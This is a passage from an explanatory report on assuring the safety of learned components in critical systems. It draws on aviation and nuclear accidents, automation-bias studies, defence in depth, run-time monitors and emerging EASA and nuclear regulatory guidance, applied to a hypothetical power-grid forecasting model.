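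For several minutes the captain kept correcting the movements. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trim the aircraft needed, and the first officer used too little. By the end, holding the nose up took more than 100 pounds of force, over the regulatory limit of 75. All 189 people on board died.

The first officer had asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude to find out which instruments were right. The controller's radar display showed the altitude that the aircraft itself was transmitting, so this was not the independent check it seemed to be.

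After this crash, regulators told airlines to give pilots written instructions on how to respond, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, but they did not require formal training. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off. Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders:

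- MCAS first pushed the nose down at 5:40:00.
- At 5:40:35, the first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the crew used them about three seconds later.
- The stabiliser was still tilted well towards nose-down and the engines were near take-off power. The aircraft passed its maximum speed at 5:41:21, which set off another warning that continued until the end.
- At 5:41:47, the first officer said that the electric trim was not working. He tried the hand-operated wheel, and seconds later said that this was not working either.
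- At about 5:43:11, the electric trim worked again, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down one last time ten seconds later.
- The recorders stopped at 5:43:44.

All 157 people on board died even though the crew followed the most important instruction within 40 seconds. The sequence lasted 3 minutes and 44 seconds, four seconds longer than the first Lion Air crew had needed to find the right switches.

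Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false sensor reading. The NTSB responded that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The French investigators, in BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, list inappropriate crew actions alongside MCAS.

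Both explanations can be true, but a safety assessment has to estimate how often ordinary crews will recover, and here only one of three did. Three flights are too few for a reliable rate, but they are hard to reconcile with the assumption that pilots will respond as expected.

In seven recommendations to the FAA, the NTSB said that Boeing and other manufacturers should reassess every case in which they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts that could appear at the same time. The FAA should develop better methods for testing such assumptions, write them into its rules, and tell foreign regulators about the problem. It should also set standards for systems that show pilots what to do first when many alerts go off together, and then require these systems on airliners. World of Aviation reported that Boeing said MCAS would in future compare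 both sensors.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a pressure relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant opened as it should and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. *Report of the President's Commission* found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut.

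The pressuriser's water level gauge also misled the operators. It showed a rising level, which normally means that the reactor has plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. But with the valve stuck open, the level could rise while the reactor was losing water.

The control room also made it hard to notice anything unusual. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. Operators can learn very little from a new alarm when dozens of others are already on. Operators also said that a maintenance tag hid one of the indicator lights for the emergency water supply.

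A licence shows only that an operator can do what the examiners thought to test. BTW Media, citing the commission, notes that the operators had performed above the national average in the licensing process. The commission nevertheless called their training deficient because it had not prepared them for this kind of accident.

The same failure had already happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes the plant's reactor as nearly identical. The pressure fell while the pressuriser level rose, and the operators there also interrupted the emergency cooling. They then closed a second valve in the same line, and the core was undamaged.

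The lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in time. Devanney recounts in *TMI Lessons* that the plant's owner later demanded four billion dollars from the NRC for failing to pass it on, and that the NRC rejected the claim. At Davis-Besse and on the first Lion Air flight, the people on duty had prevented a disaster, so others treated what had happened as a minor event.

### Experiments on over-reliance

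Instruments misled the pilots and reactor operators. A supervisor who checks a learned model's forecasts also faces automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when one has the information to see that it is wrong.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention, and the others had only the gauges. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

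Experience helps only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, giving them suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the last 40 images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
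| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. If the grid supervisor did as badly, the miss rate would be more than five times the assumed 1 in 10.

These percentages don't transfer directly to a control room, because neither experiment involved grid operators and misclassifying a mammogram isn't the same as missing a power shortage. The experiments may also understate the problem, since people probably check a system less carefully when it is nearly always right. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions on almost a third of the images in the main set, while a good forecaster is dangerously wrong about once a year. The results are a good reason to measure the supervisor's performance before relying on it.

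*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader criticism that many approaches to AI safety leave operators and users to notice risks, and so shift responsibility onto them. This is a fair objection to a company that adds a human reviewer at the end of a project and does nothing else. It is weaker when the company gives the reviewer independent information, time and authority, because the reviewer may then catch problems that nobody designed for.

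### When people do rescue the system

People rescue automated systems often enough that removing the people would be a mistake. The first Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS and had no procedure for it, but they improvised a recovery, which an automatic monitor that checks for known faults could not have done. The operators at Davis-Besse also recovered from a valve failure that their instruments made hard to understand.

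The Lion Air crew had the advantage of a second set of working instruments and a standby instrument to show which set was right. The captain also had a reason to suspect the sensor, and a third pilot was free to watch. The cutout switches stopped the software from moving the stabiliser at all, and the crew used them while they could still control the aircraft. The Ethiopian crew used the same switches sooner, but the stabiliser was already far out of position and the speed was rising, so switching off the automation was not enough to correct the stabiliser's position.

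The equivalent in a control room would be an override that stops the model's forecasts from reaching dispatch and immediately requests a safe amount of reserve. A button that only stops the forecasts would leave the grid with too little reserve when the supervisor discovers the problem.

### Five questions about the grid supervisor

The accidents suggest five questions to ask before a safety assessment counts on anyone to catch a fault.

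| Question | In the accidents | For the grid supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| What do they see? | The valve light showed a command | Does the screen show the reserve that plants have confirmed, or only what dispatch has requested? |
| How long do they have? | Boeing assumed 3 seconds, but one crew needed 3 minutes 40 | Is there time to start slow plants after noticing the error? |
| Is their information independent? | The radar showed the aircraft's own altitude data | Does any screen still show the real wind if the model's weather feed freezes? |
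| How often do they practise? | Pilots received instructions without formal training | When did each shift team last handle a bad forecast? |
| What else demands attention? | Several warnings went off at once | How many alarms are active on a cold evening? |

Suppose, with invented numbers as before, that each forecast arrives 20 minutes before the period it covers and that the reserve plants need 12 minutes to start. The supervisor then has 20 − 12 = 8 minutes to notice a bad forecast, check it and request more reserve. If the company requires a manager's approval that takes 10 minutes, the supervisor cannot prevent the shortage, however alert they are.

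To check whether the supervisor's information is independent of the model's, the analyst can trace each number on the supervisor's screens back to its source. If the weather feed freezes, a wind map drawn from the same feed would agree with the model and make the supervisor more confident in the wrong forecast. The metered output of the wind farms would reveal the error, because it comes from the farms themselves.

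Supervisors will also get almost no practice from real events. A model that just meets its limit makes about one dangerous under-forecast a year, and the monitor catches nine out of ten, which leaves about one every ten years for the supervisors to catch. If five teams share the shifts, each team will see one about every 50 years, so any skill at catching them has to come from exercises.

The supervisors' attention is harder to protect, because highlighting unusual forecasts on the screen, the obvious remedy, would make them less attentive. If the software wrongly highlighted 1% of the year's 35,040 forecasts, the supervisors would see about 350 false warnings for every dangerous forecast the model makes. They would soon learn that they can almost always safely ignore the highlights.

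### Measuring the miss rate

The operator can test the 1 in 10 figure for the supervisor with exercises in a training simulator. The main lesson from Boeing's tests is to simulate the cause of the fault and let its effects follow. An exercise that only replaces the forecast with a wrong number would leave the wind map correct, making the error easier to spot than in reality. The trainers should instead freeze the weather feed, so that every screen depending on it also freezes, and add the alarms and phone calls of a busy evening.

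People who know they are being tested look harder for errors. The trainers can reduce this effect by hiding the bad forecasts among many ordinary ones. An eight-hour session contains 32 forecasts, and some sessions should contain no bad forecast at all. The trainers should measure the time from when a bad forecast arrives to when the supervisor requests enough extra reserve. The Lion Air captain first reacted in less than two seconds, but not with the action that would have solved the problem.

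A few successful exercises are weak evidence that supervisors will catch bad forecasts. If supervisors missed 1 in 10 bad forecasts, they would still have about a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 in a row. The operator therefore needs 29 exercises without a miss, about six for each of the five teams, to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 10. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of fault in the exercises. Supervisors who reliably notice a frozen weather feed may still miss a shortage caused by traders reacting to the forecast.

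Now suppose the exercises show that supervisors miss half of the bad forecasts. The earlier calculation becomes:

- Losses per year = 350 × p × 1/10 × 1/2 = 17.5p
- p is therefore at most 0.01 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 0.00057, or about 1 in 1,750

The model would have to be five times better than the operator had planned. The operator could try to improve the supervisors' screens and training, then repeat the exercises. If the miss rate stays at one half, the safety assessment should use that figure, and the operator will have to make up the lost protection elsewhere in the system.

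## Building independent protection around the model

If supervisors miss half of the dangerous forecasts that reach them, the operator has to stop more of these forecasts earlier. Suppose the model just meets its original limit of 1 in 350 and so makes about one dangerous under-forecast a year. If the automatic protection misses a fraction m of them:

- Losses per year = 1 × m × 1/2
- To meet the target, m must be at most 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, or 1 in 50

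Nuclear engineers avoid relying heavily on a single safeguard. They place several in succession and try to make sure that no single fault can defeat them all. The monitor in the earlier calculations missed 1 in 10, and the operator could add other safeguards in the same way instead of trying to build a monitor that misses only 1 in 50.

### Five levels of defence

Nuclear engineers call this approach defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) divides it into five levels, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails. The last column adds a rough equivalent for the grid example.

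| Level | Aim | Means in a nuclear plant | Equivalent on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Robust design, operating limits | An accurate forecast from fresh data |
| 2 | Detect failures and regain control | Limitation and protection systems | A monitor that rejects bad forecasts |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems such as emergency cooling | Fast automatic reserves |
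| 4 | Limit severe accidents | Extra safety features, accident guidelines | Planned disconnection of chosen customers |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release | Emergency response on and off the site | Emergency power for hospitals, restarting the grid |

The levels back one another up only if they fail for different reasons, so the guide says they should be independent "as far as is practicable". This is why nuclear engineers separate protection from ordinary control. A reactor's control system adjusts the plant continuously, while its protection system shuts the reactor down if a measurement crosses a set limit. If both used the same sensor, one faulty reading could cause the control system to put the reactor in a dangerous state and prevent the protection system from detecting it. A separate protection system can also be much simpler, which makes it easier to verify.

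Engineers can add a second safeguard of the same kind (redundancy), which helps when parts break at random. Adding one that works differently (diversity) also helps when the design itself has a flaw. The NRC warns in its guidance that equipment from a different manufacturer does not necessarily have a different design. Likewise, two forecasting models from rival suppliers could both fail on the same cold evening if they were trained on the same weather records.

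Some safeguards work without detecting a fault. The IAEA guide gives the example of a control rod that moves out of the core by mistake, which speeds up the nuclear reaction. A plant can monitor the rod's position and shut down quickly, but its designers can also limit how fast the rod moves and how much it affects the reaction. The grid equivalent is a minimum reserve that dispatch requests regardless of what the model forecasts.

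### The flood at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had several levels of defence, and a single flood defeated most of them. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) reconstructs the accident. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute.

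The tsunami began to arrive about 41 minutes after the earthquake. It flooded generators, batteries, pumps and electrical panels. Within five minutes, five of the six reactor units had lost AC power, and three of them soon lost battery power too. Staff in those control rooms could no longer read instruments or operate valves. The fuel in three reactors melted.

The IAEA's report on the Fukushima Daiichi accident finds that the flood led to common-cause failures at each of the first three levels of defence. One generator at Unit 6 survived because it stood above the flood and was air-cooled. Workers later connected it to Unit 5 as well, and neither reactor melted down.

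The plant's designers had estimated the tsunami hazard mainly from historical records. Before the accident, the plant's owner made a trial calculation with a different method, which gave flood levels similar to those that occurred. The owner was still evaluating the result in 2011 and had taken no extra precautions. A learned component also depends on past records. If engineers set the monitor's limits from the same records, an event unlike any in them can cause both the component and the monitor to fail.

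### How a shared cause spoils redundancy

Common-cause failures need not be as dramatic as a tsunami. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, gives figures for emergency diesel generators in American nuclear plants. A generator fails to start in about 0.00222 of attempts, or 1 in 450. For a plant with two:

- If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.00222 × 0.00222 ≈ 0.0000049 of attempts, or about 1 in 200,000.
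- Shared causes disable both in 0.0000127 to 0.0000322 of attempts, or between 1 in 79,000 and 1 in 31,000.

Both generators are therefore about three to seven times as likely to fail from a shared cause as from independent failures at the same time. If engineers halved each generator's rate of independent failure, these coincident failures would fall to a quarter, but failures from a shared cause would stay the same.

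The shared-cause estimate is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about how plants test their generators, and because Degonish's data contain only one event in which both generators failed to start, compared with about 145 independent failures. An operator would usually have no such data for a forecasting model and its monitor. The model and monitor may also share more than two generators do, for example a weather feed.

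### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets aerospace engineers use a component that they cannot fully verify. A simple monitor checks the component while it operates, and if the system approaches a limit, a switch transfers control to a simple backup. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes this as a pattern for functions too complex to approve at the level of assurance they would otherwise need. Engineers put most of their verification effort into the monitor, the switch and the backup.

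Independent protection only works if engineers can write an exact specification for the monitor and show that no failure of the AI can disable it. Any program that prepares data for both the model and the monitor needs the same level of assurance as the monitor, even if the program seems unimportant. In the grid example, this could be a short script that fills gaps in the weather data.

The simulated delivery drone in the RL-STPA study, which had no such monitor, shows why the choice of limit matters. It often failed in strong winds, but it also came closer to a tree than the permitted 0.25 metres in still air. The monitor should measure the distance to the tree, because a backup that took over only in strong winds would have missed the violation in still air.

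The limit has to be further out than 0.25 metres because switching and braking take time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone flies at 2 metres per second, the switch takes 0.2 seconds and the backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared:

- Distance flown before the backup takes over = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres
- Braking distance = 2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.5 metres
- Limit = 0.25 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.15 metres from the tree

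If the switch took a full second, the limit would be 2.75 metres.

A cautious limit causes false alarms. A monitor that stops the drone within 1.15 metres of any tree would stop it in every gap narrower than 2.3 metres, even when it was flying safely down the middle. Engineers could have the monitor also calculate whether the drone is heading for the tree, but that would add code to verify. Frequent switching is also risky. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), which proposes the same arrangement for AI in networks, identifies the speed and smoothness of the handover as a significant technical problem. People may also turn off a monitor that keeps interrupting them for no reason.

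There is less evidence on how well such monitors work with learned components. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) mentions that a Boeing team tried run-time monitoring in a flight simulator and other researchers tried it on a simulated cruise control, but it gives no detection rates. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most papers on monitoring describe local safeguards and don't connect them to the system's requirements or to evidence from simulation.

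### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that AI safety should rely mainly on external protection, because trying to make an opaque model trustworthy in itself is difficult and usually provides little credible assurance. They say engineers should treat the model as an untrusted black box and check its outputs from outside, which they call "safe use of AI" as opposed to "safe AI". Winther and Fredriksen (2025) make the same distinction in *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI* and argue that even an AI that controls a dangerous system does not necessarily have to be safe itself.

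This is a strong argument for a component with a narrow purpose, but it depends on several conditions that may not hold.

One requirement is that the monitor can recognise danger. An aircraft's monitor can compare a measured altitude with a limit. On the grid, the hazard is too little reserve for a coming shortfall. Nobody can measure that shortfall yet, so a monitor would need its own forecast to check for the hazard directly. In practice it has to look for warning signs, such as out-of-date weather data. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar difficulty with perception, where the monitor may need AI too. They want that AI to differ from the one it checks and to be demonstrably more reliable, but someone would still have to provide evidence for a learned component. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it reasonable to avoid AI in the monitor, because the monitor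 needs more assurance than the component it watches.

The monitor also needs trustworthy inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that an autonomous vehicle uses machine learning to build its picture of the world, and that nobody can assure the picture's accuracy. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same picture will approve a path through them.

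A third condition is that there is a safe state to fall back on. At Fukushima Unit 1, the control logic of one cooling system treated a loss of power as a broken pipe and signaled the valves to close. That is the safe response to a broken pipe, but during the flood it shut off the reactor's cooling. The control room took about three hours to fully understand this. At Unit 2, operators had started a different cooling system just before the power failed. Its valves stayed open, and it ran for almost three days. The safe position for a valve therefore depended on what had gone wrong. Stopping is also not a safe fallback for an aircraft in flight or for a power grid, which needs reserve in every interval.

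The model's quality still matters when it has external protection. If the model made a dangerous under-forecast in 1 in 10 stressed intervals, there would be 35 a year, and the protection could miss only 1 in 1,750 of them. The argument for relying on external protection is weaker still for general-purpose AI because, as Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say, it is hard to specify, let alone check, what counts as a correct output. Their call for engineers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" goes too far, because more depends on how the model behaves when its outputs are hard to check from outside.

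### The nuclear regulators' principles

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) published joint principles that also favour external protection. Their paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance. Trust may therefore have to come from the architecture around the AI. The regulators suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside the AI, and having conventional systems limit its inputs and outputs. If every output that the limits allow is safe, an unexpected failure does much less harm.

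They sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. Among the serious cases, they distinguish those where people can verify an output before anyone acts on it from those where there isn't enough time. When there isn't time, either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to make up for its failure. A person supervises the grid forecaster, but if exercises show that supervisors miss half of the bad forecasts, the operator should design for the case where nobody can verify the output in time.

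The regulators also describe how an AI with no safety role can add risk. Suppose a plant uses AI to decide which turbine maintenance it can skip. If the turbine then trips more often, so does the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often. Similarly, an AI forecaster that saves money by keeping reserves low could make a grid rely more on its fast automatic reserves.

The principles are a starting point, and the document states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. It also says that some failures may have such serious consequences that using AI would be very hard to justify.

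In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's later RegLab project, regulators, plant operators and technology developers applied similar ideas to a mock safety case for an AI that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data. According to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, about 30 people attended a workshop on the case in Toronto in October 2025. Participants wanted AI systems to give reasons that people can audit, but concluded that explainability is not enough where failures have serious consequences and that defence in depth is still essential, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*.

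Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports some of the measures participants proposed. Rule-based software or physics models could check the AI's output, and tight limits could prevent its use outside the conditions it was trained on. Participants insisted most on diverse and redundant barriers when they considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. The same concern applies to the grid, because if the operator contracts fewer reserve plants on the strength of the model's forecasts, a conservative backup system may need reserve power that is no longer available.

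The exercise shows that people with different interests can agree on these measures, but it did not test the measures on a working plant. In May 2026, about 40 participants from eight countries considered a harder case, AI agents that plan maintenance with or without human supervision. OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) says a public report will follow.

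### Three protections for the grid

The operator in the grid example can now replace its single monitor with three protections. All the numbers are again invented.

**A plausibility check based on physics** compares the wind power implied by the weather feed with the output the wind farms' meters report. A turbine's output depends on wind speed in a known way, so an ordinary program can convert the feed's wind speeds into megawatts. On the evening when the feed froze, the feed implies 2,000 megawatts and the meters show 1,300. The 700-megawatt difference exceeds the 300-megawatt limit, so the program rejects the model's forecast. It also enforces the hazard analysis's 30-minute limit on the age of weather data.

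When a forecast is rejected, dispatch uses a fallback forecast. It adds the latest metered shortfall, 450 megawatts, to the largest increase on record over the same length of time, 500 megawatts, and requests the total of 950. This is enough to cover the real shortfall of 900. The fallback forecast is usually much too high, but it does not need the weather feed. If the meters also fail, dispatch requests a fixed amount based on the largest past shortfalls.

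A reserve floor requires dispatch to request at least 500 megawatts on winter evenings, whatever the forecast. Applying it takes only a clock and a calendar. The floor would have covered the evening when traders reacted to a forecast surplus and left the grid 500 megawatts short. The check could not have helped then, because the weather data were correct.

The operator's own engineers, not the model's supplier, should write these programs and run them on a separate computer. The check takes about 1 of the 8 minutes available before the reserve plants have to start. Dispatch should return to the model only after four acceptable forecasts in a row, so that plants don't keep starting and stopping.

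A stricter limit for the check catches more bad forecasts but also rejects more good ones. Suppose each false rejection makes dispatch hold an extra 500 megawatts for 15 minutes, at £20 per megawatt-hour. That costs 500 × 0.25 × £20 = £2,500. The weather feed freezes dangerously 0.5 times a year, supervisors miss half of the errors that get through the check, and a loss causes £100 million of harm. The table leaves out the effect of the floor.

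| Limit | Frozen feeds missed | Good forecasts rejected per year | Cost of extra reserve | Average harm | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | 1 in 50 | 3,504 | £8.8 million | £0.5 million | £9.3 million |
| 300 MW | 1 in 20 | 350 | £0.9 million | £1.3 million | £2.1 million |
| 600 MW | 1 in 4 | 35 | £0.1 million | £6.3 million | £6.3 million |

The middle limit is the cheapest overall, but it allows 0.5 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 0.0125 losses a year, which is above the target. The floor brings losses down to the target by covering some of the shortfalls the check misses.

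| Cause | Dangerous under-forecasts per year | Check misses | Too big for the floor | Supervisor misses | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weather feed | 0.5 | 1 in 20 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 2 | 0.005 |
| Market reaction | 0.1 | All | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 0.005 |

With the old monitor and the same supervisors, these two causes would have led to 0.075 losses a year, or one every 13 years. Now they lead to 0.01, or one every 100 years. If the floor adds an average of 200 megawatts for four hours on 150 evenings a year, it costs 200 × 4 × 150 × £20 = £2.4 million annually. It prevents about 0.05 losses a year, worth £5 million, so the benefit exceeds the cost.

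### Failures that would still get through

The two causes in the table use up the whole target, and some failures would pass all three protections:

- **A stronger market reaction.** If traders cut their generation by 1,200 megawatts instead of 800, the forecast surplus of 300 becomes a shortage of 900. The check finds nothing wrong, so the fallback never starts, and the floor covers only 500.
- **Reserve in the wrong place.** Dispatch may request enough power from plants behind a congested line. None of the protections considers where the reserve is.
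- **False meter readings.** The model, the check and the fallback all use metered data. A fault or an intruder in the network that carries the readings could mislead all three, and the floor would not cover a large shortfall.
- **A shortage at an unexpected time.** The floor does not apply during a heatwave in June, when traders could react to a forecast in the same way.
- **Plants that cannot deliver.** Severe cold can raise demand and also freeze equipment at the reserve plants. Dispatch then requests the right amount and receives much less.

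The operator can reduce some of these risks, for example by spreading reserve across regions or testing reserve plants in cold weather. Severe cold is the closest parallel to the flood at Fukushima because it creates the need for reserve and disables the reserve at the same time. A supervisor could do little about severe cold, so if it caused uncontrolled load shedding once in 100 years, that alone would use up the entire target.

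## Gathering evidence about a learned component

The operator's calculations assume that the model makes a dangerous under-forecast in no more than 1 of 350 stressed intervals, or about once a year. Before installing the model, the operator needs evidence that this is true. It can examine how the supplier built the model, test the model, or try to prove mathematically how it behaves.

### The gap in traceability

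Aviation regulators rely heavily on evidence about how engineers built a program. Under DO-178C, the current version of the aviation software standard, engineers break down what the software must do into increasingly detailed requirements and write code to meet them. Every requirement has to link to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every line of code has to link back to a requirement. A line with no requirement is either a mistake or does something nobody asked for.

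A conventional forecasting program could meet this standard. If an auditor asked about the line that limits how much wind power can drop in 15 minutes, the engineers could point to a requirement with the same limit and a test that checks it. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, called weights, and engineers can't point to a requirement for why one weight is 0.37 and not 0.41. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe this gap in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* from the point of view of two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company.

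The original value of traceability is debatable. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good development practice is evidence that a program might contain no faults, but not that a program with faults would fail less than once in a billion hours. They also complain that the industry has collected little data on how well the recommended practices work. Others have used the same argument to defend the standard, because regulators have to certify software on some other basis if nobody can demonstrate such a low failure rate.

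Neither position helps much with a forecaster, because every forecaster makes errors. The operator therefore needs evidence about how often the model is dangerously wrong.

### The European replacement, step by step

EASA, the European aviation regulator, is developing a substitute called learning assurance, which requires the developer to show that the data, training and tests were sound and that the finished model performs well enough. Grid operators don't have to follow aviation guidance, but the same steps would work for the forecaster.

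The developer begins with the model's requirements and its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which people may use it. For the forecaster, the domain might include temperatures from −15 to 35 °C, up to 6,000 megawatts of wind power and weather data no more than 30 minutes old. Combinations of conditions matter as much as the individual limits, because a windy evening at −15 °C affects the grid very differently from a still one.

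The domain then determines what data the developer needs. The records have to be accurate, complete and representative of the conditions in which the model will work. Five years of records contain about 175,000 intervals, but only about 1,750 are stressed. If only 20 of those come from very cold, windless evenings, the developer has to find more data or exclude such evenings from the domain.

Developers also have to keep the training and test data independent. If they sorted the intervals into the two sets at random, the model might train on the interval at 18:15 and be tested on the one at 18:30, when almost nothing had changed. It would score well without having learned to forecast an unfamiliar evening. Setting aside whole winters for testing avoids this.

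The developer trains the model offline and then freezes it. EASA expects developers to document the whole process, from the raw records to the finished weights, so that an investigator can trace how each version was produced. This documentation would reveal the deletion described in the earlier hazard analysis, in which a data engineer removed last January's records as outliers.

The developer next verifies the trained model on the independent data. In its guidance, EASA asks for evidence of generalisation, which means performing well on new inputs from the same domain, and for numerical limits on how much worse the model could do on those inputs. Mathematical theory provides such limits, but for large networks they are often too loose to be useful, so developers depend mainly on testing. EASA also asks for robustness, so that, for example, a forecasting model does not predict a surplus instead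 of a shortage because one thermometer reads half a degree too high.

Finally, the developer transfers the model to the hardware that will run it. Aircraft computers are less powerful than the ones used for training, so engineers may have to convert the model, for example by rounding its weights. They must document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can't check for this one part at a time and have to assess the model after integrating it into the larger system.

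Transferring a trained model to a control room can introduce errors even when there is plenty of computing power. The training software might replace a missing wind reading with the previous value, while the control room's software replaces it with zero. The same weights would then produce different forecasts. The operator can catch this by running data from a few hundred recorded evenings through both versions and comparing the results.

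These steps are good at exposing careless development, but they link a requirement to related data and tests, which is a looser link than one to a line of code. An auditor can confirm that the records contain enough cold evenings, but not which part of the network handles them, if any. The tests therefore have to provide more of the assurance than they do for conventional software.

### What EASA's guidance covers

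EASA (2026) classifies AI by how it shares work with people. At Level 0, the AI only gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision. EASA has added the higher levels to its guidance one at a time.

| Level | What the AI does | First covered by a concept paper | In the 2025 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person gather information or decide | 2021 | Yes |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | 2024 | Yes |
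| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | 2026 (proposed) | No |

In the grid example, dispatch turns each forecast into reserve requests while a supervisor watches. This arrangement resembles Level 2, but it would be closer to Level 1 if the supervisor had to approve every request.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that is its first step towards formal rules on AI, in response to the AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, the latter being where a program finds patterns in data without recorded answers. The proposal leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this general framework to the rules for each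 part of aviation.

EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that, under the proposal, systems may not keep learning while in operation and EASA would initially restrict how critical an AI system's function may be. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that people must remain the only decision-makers, which would seem to rule out Level 2 in such uses.

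On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of formal rules. The proposal adds coverage of Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August. The paper indicates what developers should prepare for, but they cannot certify against it yet.

### The unfinished standard

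European and American standards bodies have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software, and regulators in both places could accept it as a way to meet their rules.

Progress on the standard has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft, with a later target of 31 December 2026. Companion reports with worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

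The first version of the standard will cover only models trained offline by supervised learning, and only functions up to level C, the level for software whose failure would have "major" effects. It leaves out information security and human factors. If a hazard assessment puts the function at level A or B, the developer can't use the standard. Uncontrolled load shedding can kill people, so under aviation's classes an unprotected forecaster would probably be too critical for the standard. This gives the operator another reason to build independent protection around the forecaster.

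Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic objection from the American regulator, the FAA, which thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA would prefer evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error, how confident engineers can be in that figure, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Littlewood and Strigini's criticism of DO-178 supports the FAA. A documented process gives an operator good reasons to trust a supplier, but it can't produce a number to compare with 1 in 350.

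The FAA has tried its approach on one small case. Collins Aerospace built a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be acceptable, including the model's operational design domain, training data and test results. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. The case shows that a learned component can fit into existing procedures, but it involved little risk, so it is weak evidence that the same approach would work for a flight control system.

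### The arithmetic of failure-free tests

The standard's committee describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. For a forecasting model, "correct" can only mean that dangerous errors are rare enough, and testing is the most direct way to measure how rare they are.

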